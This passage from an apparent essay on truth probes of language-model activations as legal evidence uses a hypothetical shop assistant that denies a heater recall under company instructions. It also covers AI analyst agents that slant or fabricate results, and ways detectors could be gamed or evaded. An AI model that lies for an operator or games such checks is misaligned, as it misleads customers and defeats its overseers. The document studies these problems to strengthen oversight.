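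These studies don't show which probe settings AI developers disclose when they cite probe readings in system cards (the safety documents that accompany a model's release) or incident reports. They do indicate what an outsider would need to check such a reading: the five choices, the model version, the full conversation, including standing instructions, the probe's sign and the data used to set it, and a list of the other specifications the developer had tried. If the developer also published the activation and the probe's weights, the outsider could recompute the score in seconds, but she couldn't try another layer or training set without access to the model.

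*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) studies this kind of limit by varying how much of a model's response an auditor can use and how many transcripts she has. Its lie-detection probes receive the question and the reply but not the system prompt. An auditor with the same inputs could miss the effects of the shop's instructions, which the persona and compliance tests suggest can be large. She may also lack examples of the relevant lies. The researchers used three further kinds of lie to test whether their probes generalized, but they had data on all three only for Llama, and on just one for Gemma.

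### Preregistered probe studies

No published study appears to have preregistered a truth probe's whole specification, including its threshold, though a few recent studies have preregistered parts of probe experiments.

*Before the Choice* (2026) tested whether a probe could find information in a model's activations about an option the model had not chosen. The procedure would also suit a truth probe, though this was not one. The researchers announced the test and the required sample beforehand, then ran it on 293 pairs of cases. The probe performed near chance and far worse than a baseline that used the text and the model's observed choice. They recorded the hypothesis as not met and barred the use of the same test data to select new methods. They then investigated whether the activations lacked the information or the probe had failed to read it.

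*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026), which probes for intermediate values in calculations, labels the status of each analysis. "Pre-registered" means that the researchers froze the thresholds and labels in a dated version of their code before the run. Other labels mark exploratory work, pilots, and analyses that they thought of later but wrote down how to interpret before seeing the results. They also note that, for one model, they already knew the chance-level results when they registered a comparison with them.

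Tran's study comes closest to a preregistered truth probe. On Qwen2.5-7B, the frozen probe's score rose both when the model kept a wrong answer and when it switched to the correct one, so Tran concluded that the probe followed the answer the model settled on, true or not. He preregistered two replications on four models, but the 15 per cent limit he set in advance applied to how often the model corrected an error without being given the answer. His check of the probe on held-out questions, which he labels post hoc, clearly supported the finding on Qwen2.5-7B, partly supported it on Llama-3-8B, and did not support it on four other models.

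Kumar also calls his predictions preregistered and writes that he fixed them before collecting data. One was that if deception has a single direction, a probe trained on any one dataset should reach an AUROC of at least 0.90 on all the others. The predictions include numerical cut-offs for several such tests but don't specify a layer.

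## What happens when many experts analyse the same data

Published probe studies differ in their analytic choices, but they also use different models and data, so comparing them doesn't show how often the choices alone would reverse a conclusion. Many-analyst studies measure this directly by giving independent teams the same data and question, letting each choose its own analysis, and counting how many reach each conclusion. Researchers have run such studies with brain scans, football records and speech recordings, and recently with AI systems as the analysts.

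### Brain scans and red cards

Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams the same brain-imaging data. The scans came from 108 people performing a task about decisions under risk, according to *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*. The teams tested nine hypotheses, each about whether a particular brain region showed significant activity linked to some feature of the task. Poldrack, who co-authored the study, writes in *Analytic variability and multiverse analysis* that between 20 and 40 per cent of teams reported a positive result for five of the nine.

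Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) had earlier asked 29 teams whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty teams found that they were, and nine did not. Coretta, Casillas and colleagues note in *Multidimensional signals and analytic flexibility* that the teams used 21 different combinations of control variables, and that neither the teams' preconceptions nor other analysts' ratings of their work predicted their results.

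A lawsuit usually has two experts. If 28 of 70 teams answer yes, two teams picked at random will contradict each other 49 per cent of the time. If 14 answer yes, the figure is 32 per cent, and for the 29 red-card teams it is 44 per cent. So two experts could easily disagree even if neither had any interest in the outcome.

Counting yes and no answers can exaggerate how much analysts disagree. A brain map holds a statistic for every small volume of the brain, and a team needs a cutoff to turn those statistics into a yes or no. So two teams with nearly identical maps could report opposite conclusions, just as two experts can agree on a probe's score but disagree about the threshold. The brain-imaging teams also submitted their maps without a cutoff, which lets other researchers compare the statistics directly.

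Some of the disagreement may also be avoidable. In *One data set, many analysts*, Kummerfeld and Jones (2023) identify three pitfalls that they think contributed to it. According to Coretta and colleagues, Auspurg and Brüderl reanalysed the red-card study and argued that some teams had interpreted the question differently. The heater experts would have the same problem if one tested the claim in an empty conversation and the other in the original exchange. If they agreed on the question beforehand, they would avoid this problem, but they would still have to choose a layer and a threshold.

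### Choosing what to measure

The speech study is closer to probing, because its teams had to decide what to measure before they could do any statistics. Coretta and colleagues gave them 900 recorded sentences in which 30 German speakers named objects in typical colours, such as an orange mandarin, or unusual ones, such as a yellow cherry. The teams had to find out whether speakers talk differently when the combination is unusual. They could measure pitch, duration or loudness over a vowel, a word or the whole sentence, and take an average or a maximum. Someone building a probe makes much the same decision when choosing a token position and a rule for combining tokens.

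Forty-six teams submitted analyses, and the organisers could combine the results of 33. Thirteen of those 33 teams (39 per cent) reported at least one statistically reliable effect, but the organisers' best estimate of the overall effect was close to zero. The organisers counted 119 different procedures.

The figure of 39 per cent should be treated with caution, because a single reliable effect counted as a positive result and teams submitted between one and 16 statistical models, so those that ran more models had more chances. The teams called only 45 of the 192 individual estimates reliable. The estimates ranged from −0.7 to 1.01 standard deviations, which for vowel length would mean from 23 milliseconds shorter to 34 milliseconds longer. But an unusual colour could lengthen one word and shorten another, so estimates with opposite signs don't necessarily conflict.

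Coretta and colleagues also found that the standard deviation was about 0.02 between teams and 0.13 between analyses within a team. They hadn't planned this calculation and advise caution. If it is right, one expert could produce most of the spread by varying her own analysis.

The analysts' prior beliefs, their years of experience and the ratings their work received from other teams explained little of the variation in results. This suggests that a court is unlikely to settle a conflict between probes reliably by preferring the more senior expert, or by asking a third expert which method looks sounder on paper. The reviewers of the speech analyses had no recordings with known answers to test the methods on, but a reviewer of truth probes can test them on labelled statements, and should learn more from that than from reading the two experts' reports.

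### AI analysts and their instructions

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, replaced the human teams with AI agents built on four language models from 2025. Each agent received a dataset, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate. It then wrote and ran its own analysis and stated whether the results supported the hypothesis. The three datasets were the red-card records, a trial of AI assistance for programmers, and American election surveys with questions about television news.

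A separate AI auditor read the transcript of every run and rejected those with serious faults, such as invented results or an estimate of the wrong quantity. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 passed. On the election surveys, estimates from the passing runs still ranged from negative to positive, although every agent had the same data and was estimating the same quantity.

Bertran and colleagues used programs as analysts, so they could vary the instructions and hold everything else fixed to a degree that isn't possible with human experts. They used five versions of the instructions.

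| Version | Content of the instructions | Runs the auditor rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | The hypothesis is probably false | 21% |
| Neutral | No opinion on the hypothesis | 23% |
| Enthusiastic | The hypothesis is true | 22% |
| Confirmation-seeking | Search many specifications and present the most supportive defensible one | 53% |
| Strongly confirmation-seeking | The same, with maximum support as the overriding goal | 57% |

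The share of runs that supported the hypothesis rose from the first version to the last on all three datasets, by 34 percentage points for the election surveys and 66 for the programming trial. Most of the increase came from the instructions to search. Telling an agent that the hypothesis was true rather than false made only a modest difference, which fits the weak influence of prior beliefs in the studies of human teams.

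The confirmation-seeking instructions forbade fabrication and asked for methods that a critical reader would accept, which is roughly what an unscrupulous but careful expert would aim for. The auditor rejected more than half of these runs, which narrowed the gap between the versions but didn't close it. Unlike a court, which normally lacks this access, the auditor could read every step each agent had taken, including abandoned analyses. An auditor who saw only the final reports would probably have caught less.

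The auditor also failed to catch a simple error reliably. In just under 1 per cent of runs, an agent confused the direction of its result, for example by calling the hypothesis supported when the estimated effect went the other way. Bertran and colleagues had to correct these cases with a fixed rule that compared the sign of the estimate with the prediction. Reversing a probe's sign is the same kind of mistake, and a competent reader could miss either one because everything else in the analysis looks right.

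In a further test, they gave agents one human team's written specification from the red-card study and let the agents depart from it where they saw good reason. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's original estimate, so the decisions the team had left undocumented mattered little for that analysis. Such decisions may matter more for probes, since the teams that rebuilt Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe used very different settings.

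AI agents may favour different methods from human analysts and may overlook the same problems as each other, so these percentages don't predict how often human experts would disagree. They apply fairly directly, though, to an expert who has an AI agent build her probes. If she asks it to "find the probe that best shows the model was honest", the request could change the verdict, and the finished code might not show this.

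### Experts who believed they had a side

The organisers of the human studies paid nobody to reach a particular conclusion. Murrie and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, tested the effect of working for one side. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same set of files on sex offenders. They led some to believe that the prosecution had hired them, and others that the defence had.

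According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*, the experts received two days of training on two standard instruments for assessing offenders. When they returned some weeks later to score the files, each met a supposed lawyer for their side, who made slightly slanted but realistic remarks and hinted at more paid work. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the meeting lasted about 15 minutes, and only four of the 108 experts guessed that they were being deceived.

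One instrument, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, requires considerable judgement. On each of the three main files, experts who thought they worked for the prosecution gave scores about three points higher on average than those who thought they worked for the defence. The researchers then paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, as a trial might. In 29 per cent of pairs, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher, a gap that ordinary scoring error should produce in fewer than 3 per cent. In research settings, two experts' scores for the same person are within two points of each other 92 per cent of the time.

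The largest difference between the sides was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores were roughly normal, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score an offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the sides didn't differ. Many pairs of opposing experts would still agree or differ in the opposite direction, so the experiment doesn't show that every paid expert is biased.

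It does show that the experts' belief about who had hired them caused the difference, because the researchers assigned the sides. Data from real trials can't establish this, because lawyers look for experts who already lean their way. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* points out that field studies can detect partiality but can't explain it. Both processes could operate in the heater case. The shop's lawyers could hire an expert known to prefer probes that suit them, and she could then drift further toward their side.

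A probe would limit the most obvious form of this bias. Once fitted, it calculates its score from the activation, so an expert can't raise the score the way a psychologist can when judging how well a description fits an offender. The second instrument in the experiment, the Static-99, is more standardised, and its scores differed less between the sides. But prosecution experts' Static-99 scores were still more than two standard errors higher than defence experts' in 18 to 20 per cent of comparisons.

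Even when the score is settled, experts can choose how to interpret it. *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* describes how evaluators preferred to report results from a revised version of the Static-99. Those working for the defence were more likely to favour reoffending rates from routine samples over five years, which make the risk look low, and to report measures of uncertainty. Those working for the prosecution were more likely to favour rates from high-risk samples over ten years. The heater experts would face almost the same choice when picking a control set for their threshold.

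Otzipka and Volbert (2026) found a weaker effect in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, where 159 psychologists and psychology students judged the credibility of an allegation of child sexual abuse. They assigned participants to the defence, to the lawyers who represent the alleged victim alongside the prosecution, or to the court. Credibility ratings didn't differ significantly between the groups, but participants working for the defence put more weight on evidence against the allegation. A structured method for comparing hypotheses made no significant difference to either measure.

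More than half of these participants were students, and they received a small voucher or course credit, so they had less reason to please a client than Murrie's experts did. The pattern is still relevant to probes, because two experts could agree on a verdict of "probably represented as false" but give the court quite different impressions of how secure it is if one describes the tests the probe passed and the other those it failed.

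### The third scan in United States v. Semrau

An American fraud case shows how judges responded to an expert who repeated a lie-detection test after an unfavourable result. The defendant, psychologist Lorne Semrau, owned two companies that billed public health insurance for psychiatric care in nursing homes. Prosecutors accused him of using billing codes that paid too much and of charging separately for tests of involuntary movements. He said he had acted in good faith. In December 2009 he had his brain scanned by Cephos, a company that sold lie detection based on functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity.

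*United States v. Lorne Semrau* (2012), the Sixth Circuit's opinion, describes three scans. The first covered the billing codes, and Steven Laken, the head of Cephos, concluded that Semrau was "not deceptive". The second, on the same day, covered the movement tests and found him "being deceptive". Because Semrau had complained of being very tired, Laken suggested another scan on the movement tests, with shorter questions and at a later hour. He ran it in January 2010 and concluded that Semrau was "not deceptive". Only the second and third results conflict, because the first scan concerned a different accusation.

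Laken had a plausible reason for a third scan. He testified that the method wrongly labelled truthful people as liars 60 to 70 per cent of the time, and research suggested that fatigue made it less accurate. But in his report he treated a "deceptive" result as almost worthless and a "not deceptive" one as almost certainly correct, so another scan could help the client but could hardly hurt him.

Magistrate Judge Tu Pham recommended in May 2010 that the trial court exclude the fMRI evidence. In his report, summarised in Stanford Law School's *fMRI Lie Detection Fails Its First Hearing on Reliability*, he accepted that the method was testable and that researchers had published on it in peer-reviewed journals. But he found that nobody knew its error rate in real cases, that the field had no standards for conducting the test, and that scientists had not generally accepted it. He also found that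 Laken had apparently broken his own protocol by scanning Semrau again, and asked whether a fourth scan would have shown Semrau to be deceptive again. Pham noted that none of the studies Laken cited had retested a person after a "deceptive" result, in a passage that the psychologist Tal Yarkoni quotes.

The judge also objected that the defence had obtained the scans without the prosecution's knowledge, leaving the prosecution no chance to propose questions. Laken testified that nobody would have released the results if they had been unfavourable, so Semrau "risked nothing" by taking the test.

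According to Shen and Jones in *Brain Scans as Evidence*, the district court adopted the recommendation on 10 June 2010. A jury convicted Semrau on three counts of fraud, and the Sixth Circuit upheld the exclusion in 2012. Several of the judges' objections concern analytic choices, but others would apply even if an expert had fixed every choice beforehand.

| Objection | Does it concern analytic choice? | Counterpart in the heater case |
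|---|---|---|
| Laken repeated the scan after an unfavourable result | Yes | Refitting a probe after an unwelcome verdict |
| The field had no standards for the test | Yes | No agreed rule for the layer, token position or threshold |
| The defence would have withheld bad results | Yes | Specifications the expert tried but didn't report |
| The prosecution couldn't propose questions | Partly | One side alone writes the training and test statements |
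| Nobody knew the error rate in real cases | No | Validation on city facts instead of recall answers |
| The subject, aged 63, was older than those studied | No | A model or conversation unlike those in published tests |
| The scan couldn't identify a lie in any single answer | No | Little, because a probe can score one statement |
| Lie detection could intrude on the jury's role | No | Uncertain, because the model isn't a witness |

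A probe has its clearest advantage over a brain scan on the single-answer objection. Laken could say only whether Semrau had been generally truthful over a whole set of questions. He conceded that Semrau might have lied on some of the important ones, and that a scan shows what a person believes during the test, not what Semrau believed years earlier when he sent the bills. The heater experts could run the original conversation through the same version of the model and read the activations behind the disputed sentence.

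The ruling doesn't settle how a court would treat truth probes. The Sixth Circuit considered only whether the trial judge had acted within his discretion on the evidence he had seen. It also left room for better methods, including "a technology not yet envisioned", in a passage quoted in Day on Torts' *Use of Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*. A probe with a known error rate on recall answers would meet one of the main objections to the scans. But the objection about the third scan would still apply if the expert had chosen the probe after seeing its verdict.

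### Exact reruns and unlimited attempts

The court couldn't find out whether tiredness had caused the result of Semrau's second scan, because nobody could recreate his state that day. But the other side can repeat a probe analysis if it has access to the model and the expert's materials. It can recompute the expert's score, then change one choice at a time to see which choices the verdict depends on.

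An exact rerun also requires the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. Poldrack trained two kinds of classifier on 50 artificial datasets, using 1,000 seeds for each. Their average accuracy was almost identical, at about 0.728, but depending on the seed, either one could outperform the other by almost 10 per cent. Among truth probes, the seed matters most for small neural networks, which can end up with different weights from different starting points. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights has a single best solution for a given training set, though the seed may still determine which statements go into that set.

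Probes can also be checked against labelled statements, whereas in most many-analyst studies even the organisers didn't know the right answer. Excluding the probes that fail on such statements would reduce the disagreement but might not end it. *Reproducibility of findings in modern PET neuroimaging* describes a challenge based on simulated scans in which analysts' choices led to different results, even though the range of possible analyses was narrower than in a real study.

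Despite these advantages, it is much easier to try again with a probe than with a brain scan. Semrau had to return for another scan, and the date, the questions and the result all became part of the evidence. An expert with saved activations can fit thousands of probes in an afternoon without contacting anyone. The 70 brain-imaging teams each analysed the data in their own way, and if 20 to 40 per cent of them gave the less common answer, a client who hired one team at random would usually not get it. A single expert who can try every team's method will almost certainly find that answer if it exists. Unless she keeps a complete log, the other side can reproduce the probe she reports but can't tell how many she discarded.

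## Preregistration and fixed protocols

An expert who preregisters her analysis writes down every choice before she can know the result, and files the document with the court or a public registry to date it. If the other side later asks how many probes she discarded, she can show that she chose her probe before seeing its verdict. A fixed protocol removes her choice by requiring every expert to use the same specification, or the same rule for choosing one, in every case.

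Preregistration keeps an expert from changing her analysis after an unwelcome verdict, but it doesn't ensure that two experts choose the same analysis. In a court case between a customer and a shop, the customer's expert might register a probe at layer 50 and the shop's expert one at layer 12, both in good faith, and they could still reach opposite verdicts. A fixed protocol would give both experts the same verdict, though that verdict could be wrong.

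### A specimen registration

A plan to "train a linear probe on the middle layers" would constrain an expert very little. The middle third of the shop's 80-layer model has about 27 layers. With five rules for choosing the token position and three types of linear probe, the plan allows 405 specifications before she has chosen any training data or a threshold. The sample plan below specifies these choices for the heater case, using illustrative numbers.

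| Item | Registered choice |
|---|---|
| Question | Did the model represent its claim about the recall as false when it answered the customer? |
| Model version | The exact weights file the shop used, with its digital fingerprint, numerical precision and chat template |
| Text | The original conversation, including the shop's standing instructions |
| Layer rule | Of layers 32 to 64, the one with the highest validation AUROC; in a tie, the later one |
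| Token rule | Last token of the word that completes the claim; two people who have seen no scores mark it |
| Probe type | Logistic regression on standardised activations, with a penalty of 1 on large weights |
| Training and validation data | 1,000 true and 1,000 false recall claims about other products, balanced so that truth goes neither with "not" nor with obeying the shop's instructions |
| Control data | 500 true and 500 false answers about product safety, all new |
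| Thresholds | T1, which 5 per cent of the true control answers fall below; T2, which 5 per cent of the false ones exceed |
| Verdict | "Represented as false" if the score is below T1 and not above T2; "represented as true" if it is above T2 and not below T1 |
| Random seeds | Ten, which the court draws after registration; each splits the training and validation data differently |
| Control tests and pass marks | At least 180 of 200 sealed recall claims correct; higher accuracy than the same procedure reaches on any of 20 random networks |
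| No result | A failed control test, disagreement between seeds, any other combination of score and thresholds, or missing weights |
| Deviations | The reason, the date, and the verdict with and without the change |

The specimen has two thresholds because a score too weak to suggest a lie may not be evidence of honesty either. Suppose T1 is −0.5 and T2 is 0.6. A heater score of −2.4 is below T1, so the expert reports "represented as false". A score of 0.2 falls between the thresholds and would be ordinary for either a true or a false answer, so the expert reports no result.

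The sealed recall claims come from someone who works for neither side, and the expert doesn't see them or their labels before she registers. Using more claims makes it less likely that a weak probe will pass by chance. A probe that is 85 per cent accurate would get at least 18 of 20 claims right about 40 per cent of the time, but at least 180 of 200 only about 2.5 per cent of the time. A probe that is 95 per cent accurate would almost always pass the longer test. If ten independent probes with 85 per cent accuracy took the longer test, there would be a better than one in five chance that at least one passed. The court should therefore allow only one attempt, or have new claims written for each.

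The comparison with random networks uses the test that Méloux and colleagues propose. They also list shuffled labels as a way to produce chance results. Shuffling labels would take less compute for a large model, but it would be a weaker test because a probe can beat shuffled labels by picking up on wording.

Strict pass marks usually favor the shop, because the customer usually has to prove her claim and "no result" leaves it unproven. The shop's expert therefore has a reason to propose tests that few probes can pass. The registration needs to specify the pass marks for the same reason it specifies the layer.

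### Whether registration changes results

Clinical trials offer some evidence for the value of preregistration. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examines 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements against cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 per cent) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later (8 per cent). All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had been registered before publication, and registration required the researchers to name their main outcome in advance.

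Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If the investigators had been free to present that measure as the main outcome, 12 to 14 trials (48 to 56 per cent) would have counted as successes, depending on how many of the two existing successes were among the twelve. That is almost the old rate. Kaplan and Irvin draw the same conclusion but don't give the range. An expert who fits several probes and presents the most helpful one as her main analysis has the same freedom as the earlier investigators.

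However, the comparison can't separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out tougher comparison treatments as an explanation, because similar shares of the earlier and later trials used a placebo (60 and 64 per cent). They also discuss a decline in approvals of new heart drugs from about 1998, which suggests that the later trials may have tested less promising treatments. The fall from 57 to 8 per cent is large enough that registration probably explains some of it, but we can't tell how much from these data.

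Psychology has a stricter form of registration, the registered report, in which a journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the result. Scheel and colleagues (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers, looking only at the first hypothesis in each. The results supported that hypothesis in 96 per cent of the ordinary papers and 44 per cent of the registered reports. Scheel and colleagues suggest that registered reports reduce false positives, publication bias or both.

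Lawsuits have a problem similar to publication bias, because a client can withhold an unfavourable report, as Semrau's defence would have done if his brain scans had gone against him. Preregistration doesn't prevent this if the expert can quietly abandon the registered analysis. The court would have to require a report on every registered analysis, whatever the result.

Preregistration seems to have less effect when nobody reviews the plan beforehand. The share of positive results was 69 per cent in 193 preregistered psychology studies and 68 per cent in 193 similar unregistered ones. The preregistered studies had larger samples and more often included a calculation to justify the sample size, so the planning may have improved the work even though the share of positive results was no lower.

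### Deviations that nobody reports

The effect may be weaker partly because researchers often depart from their plans without saying so. *Comparing dream to reality* checked 27 preregistered studies in the journal *Psychological Science* against their plans. Twenty-five had deviated, and only one of those disclosed every deviation. Even with the plans, the checkers found it hard to tell what the researchers had decided in advance.

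Studies in other fields also often depart from their registered plans. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* found that only four of the papers it checked (28 per cent) had either followed the plan or disclosed every change. *Preregistration of Psychology Meta-Analyses* (Sandoval-Lentisco and colleagues, 2025) found that most deviations in meta-analyses went undisclosed. The Transmitter's *Null and noteworthy* describes a check of registered studies of the brain's electrical responses, in which the published criteria matched 60 per cent of those registered. Clayson, who ran the check, calls registration "not the panacea we were hoping it would be" and blames lack of time rather than fraud.

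A deviation can also improve a study. *Comparing dream to reality* points out that following a defective plan to the letter would be bad statistical judgement. Suppose the heater expert's token rule assumes that one word completes the claim, but the assistant's full answer makes the claim twice. She has to depart from the rule or extend it, and either could change the verdict. The specimen's last row requires her to report both verdicts so the court can see whether the change mattered.

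*Psychological Science* has since tightened its rules. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *When Things Don't Go According to Plan*, researchers must state which parts of a study they preregistered and whether they deviated, and the journal encourages them to list any deviations in a table. A lawsuit has one advantage over a journal, because the opposing expert has both the registration and a motive to compare it with the report line by line.

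Rubin (2025) argues in *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity* that preregistration doesn't help readers judge the severity of a test when the researchers may deviate from the plan. A severe test of a claim is one that the claim would probably fail if it were false. For probes, the objection is strong against a plan that allows changes "where appropriate", since the researchers decide what is appropriate after seeing the score. It is weaker if the plan lists the permitted changes and what triggers each one, because the changes are then part of the test.

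### Preregistration in machine learning

Bell and Kampman proposed in 2021 that machine-learning researchers preregister how they search for good settings. A researcher could register the range of settings she will consider, or the algorithm that will pick among them. The specimen fixes both, because either one alone would leave a choice open in the heater case. The range "layers 32 to 64" still leaves 33 layers to choose from, and an algorithm may pick a different layer from all 80 than from those 33.

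Bell and Kampman concede that psychologists dispute whether preregistration suits computational work, because researchers often can't predict which settings will be worth trying. They would allow preliminary experiments but keep them clearly separate from the confirmatory test. An expert could follow this by developing her probe on other products and other conversations, without using the heater conversation, and disclosing that she did so. Bell and Kampman also recommend registered reports, partly because reviewers could catch a flawed design before anyone pays for the computing.

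Uptake of preregistration has been modest. By 2021, major conferences had held several workshops that accepted only preregistered work. In 2025, Méloux and colleagues still listed preregistration among the practices that would let interpretability studies build on one another, alongside standard measures of effect size and open sharing of recorded activations. The few probe experiments on language models with preregistered parts, such as Tran's, left other choices open. A researcher who wanted to preregister a whole truth-probing study would have to adapt a form from another field.

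### Knowing the result before registering

A clinical trial is registered before the patients take the drug, so nobody can know the result yet. In the heater case, the conversation has already happened, and the model will produce practically the same activations whenever someone runs it on the transcript again. Anyone with the weights and the transcript can therefore search for a probe that suits the client and then register it. The registration would be genuine and correctly dated, but it would give the court no reason to believe that the expert chose the probe without knowing its verdict.

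The court could withhold the transcript until both experts have registered their protocols. To write suitable training data, they would need the shop's standing instructions and a general description of the claim, but not its exact wording. This works poorly when the dispute is public, because an expert who knows that the case concerns a recalled heater can type "This heater has not been recalled" into the model and get a score that may be close to the score for the original statement.

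The client can also defeat the precaution of withholding the transcript from the expert. A shop that keeps its own chat logs could try ten experts' published methods on the transcript, then hire the expert whose usual method gives the verdict it wants. She would register her method in good faith, without having seen the transcript. Withholding the transcript therefore has to be combined with some limit on the method or with a court-appointed expert.

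A neutral analyst could run both sides' registered protocols once and send the results to everyone. Neither side could then repeat an analysis after an unfavorable verdict or suppress the outcome. This is most useful for a closed model, because parties without access to the weights couldn't have tested their protocols on it beforehand. The developer, however, always has access and may have an interest in the case. If the weights are public, the neutral run may only repeat an analysis that an expert has already done privately.

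Courts could also require experts to work on a computer under the court's control, where software automatically logs every probe, including abandoned ones. The log would reveal drift in the analysis that an honest expert may not have noticed. But if the model's weights are public, an expert can run probes on another machine rented for a few hours, and the official log would not show them. Someone also has to read the log well, since Bertran and colleagues' AI auditor passed many slanted analyses even when it had full transcripts.

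Blind testing on sealed statements requires less trust in the expert. Suppose she has rehearsed on the heater sentence and found a probe that gives the right verdict for her client only because its output reverses when a sentence contains "not". Testing it on the sealed statements will reveal that flaw, whatever she knew when she registered. This narrows the set of verdicts she can defend, but if several accurate probes disagree about the heater sentence, she can still choose among them based on their verdicts.

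Fresh training data would make a rehearsal less reliable. The expert registers a recipe for the training statements, and a neutral party writes them afterwards, so the final probe is never exactly the one she tried in private. This removes most of her advantage if the private score was close to the threshold, but little of it if the score was far away. Suppose new training statements shift the heater score with a standard deviation of 1, the shifts follow a normal distribution, and she knows nothing else about the score. If her private run put the score 2 points past the threshold, the final score will fall on the same side about 92 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent if the margin was 0.5.

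These measures cover different gaps, so a court could combine them. A neutral analyst could hide the heater conversation among the 200 sealed ones, train each probe on fresh statements, run everything once and only then reveal which conversation was which. The parties would still need to disclose any earlier access, just as *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* disclosed that some results were already known. An expert who had seen the score could still have registered an accurate recipe that she expected to help her client, and the only way to rule that out is to have someone else choose the recipe.

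### One protocol for every case

A fixed protocol prevents an expert from choosing the analysis that favors her side, provided it is adopted before the dispute arises. If the rule for choosing the layer was set the year before the customer bought the heater, the shop's expert can't pick a layer that helps the shop. Nobody has to establish what she knew or how many probes she tried. If she ran the protocol on the transcript in advance, she would learn the verdict early but couldn't change it.

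A fixed protocol would also make cases comparable. When every expert uses her own probe, each method presented in court has a new and mostly untested error rate, whereas sealed tests from hundreds of analyses using one protocol would show how often it fails and on which kinds of claim. The objections to Semrau's scans included a lack of standards, which a fixed protocol would answer directly, and an unknown error rate, which it would make easier to answer.

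A fixed protocol could lead every expert to make the same mistake. The instruction-pair probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues would have been a natural candidate for a standard, since several teams have copied it. But in tests by Natarajan and colleagues, it did worse than guessing on one set of lies the model told under pressure, some of them on behalf of a company. A court that had adopted this probe would tend to favour the wrong side in such cases, and the experts' agreement would make the error harder to notice. When experts choose their own probes, at least some of them may reach the right answer.

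Natarajan and colleagues therefore advise organisations to decide which kind of deception worries them, train a probe for it, and test the probe on matching examples. This is sensible advice for a company that monitors its own models, because it gains nothing from choosing badly. In a lawsuit, however, following the advice lets the experts make the most influential choice again. They could describe the heater claim as an overt lie, a concealment, an evasion or a lie under pressure, and each description leads to a different instruction pair.

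Their synthetic tests also show that the probe named for a kind of deception is often not the best at detecting it. The matching probe beat the standard probe in 12 of 16 cases, but in eight of the 16, at least three probes for other kinds of deception did better than the matching one. So even if both experts agreed that the heater claim was a concealment, the concealment probe might not be the best one for it.

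### Rules that adapt without discretion

The protocol can use labelled data instead of an expert's description to match the probe to the case. An expert would try a fixed list of instruction pairs on known recall answers, keep the pair with the highest AUROC, and apply it to the heater sentence. The probe then varies from case to case, but two experts who follow this rule on the same data will get the same probe.

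Natarajan and colleagues tested how stable such a choice is. They split each of their ten datasets in half, picked the best of 16 targeted probes on one half and ranked all of them on the other, repeating this with ten random splits. The chosen probe came first again in 45 per cent of cases, against 6 per cent by chance, and reached the top three in 67 per cent. On a dataset of lies that the model had been told to produce, they picked the same probe every time. The choice was much less stable on a dataset where all the probes did poorly. An adaptive rule therefore also needs a minimum score, so that it returns no result when even the best probe does poorly.

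Probes trained directly on part of a test dataset did far better, with an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. This supports fixing the method for building the training data but adapting its content to each case, as in the specimen, which specifies recall claims under the shop's own instructions. Some of that performance probably came from peculiarities of each dataset, so the protocol should also specify who writes the sealed claims and require those claims to differ in style from the training claims.

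The protocol can also include branches that depend on facts both sides can check without running a probe. For example, if the disputed claim contains a negation, the protocol could require at least half of the training claims to contain one. If the assistant had standing instructions, the protocol could require every test to include them. A branch such as "use a later layer if the results look unusual" would leave the choice to the analyst's discretion again.

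### Who writes the protocol and how it ages

Developers know their models best, but they may be defendants in the cases that the protocol decides. Researchers have less at stake in those verdicts, but they have a greater interest in promoting their own methods. A committee of probe designers could easily write a standard that only its members' probes meet. The compliance test in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* already raised this risk. One group should therefore write the probe rule and another the control tests. Experts who usually work for customers and experts who usually work for companies should review both. Evidence from psychology supports using detailed protocols and reviewing them, since a more demanding registration form left researchers less room for choice and peer review of the plan reduced it further.

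A protocol that names a specific layer will soon be out of date. The probe trained on facts formatted as chat messages did well on the persona test on Llama 3.3 70B but badly on Gemma 4 31B, so a standard written for the first model would have failed on the second. Rules and pass marks should stay valid longer than layer numbers, but someone still has to rerun the control tests on each new model. Until a model has passed them, the protocol should give no result for it.

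The opposite problem arises if the shop's supplier replaces the model before the customer sues. The experts then can't run the original conversation through the version that produced it, and a verdict from its successor would be about a different model. Companies would have to keep the weights, the standing instructions and the full conversation for as long as a customer can bring a claim.

Publishing a protocol can also make it less effective. Natarajan and colleagues warn that detailed descriptions of detection methods could help someone train models whose deception is harder to detect. A developer could cause this by accident if the published test statements end up in a model's training data. The rules of the protocol have to be public so that the parties can challenge them, but the sealed statements can stay secret until they are used and be replaced after each case.

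If the protocol changes every year, an expert could pick whichever edition gives the verdict they prefer, and defend the choice by calling the older edition established or the newer one improved. The protocol should specify which edition applies, for instance the last one published before the customer filed her claim. If a later edition corrects a known error, the expert can also report its verdict, labelled as a deviation, alongside the original verdict.

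## Multiverse analysis of probes

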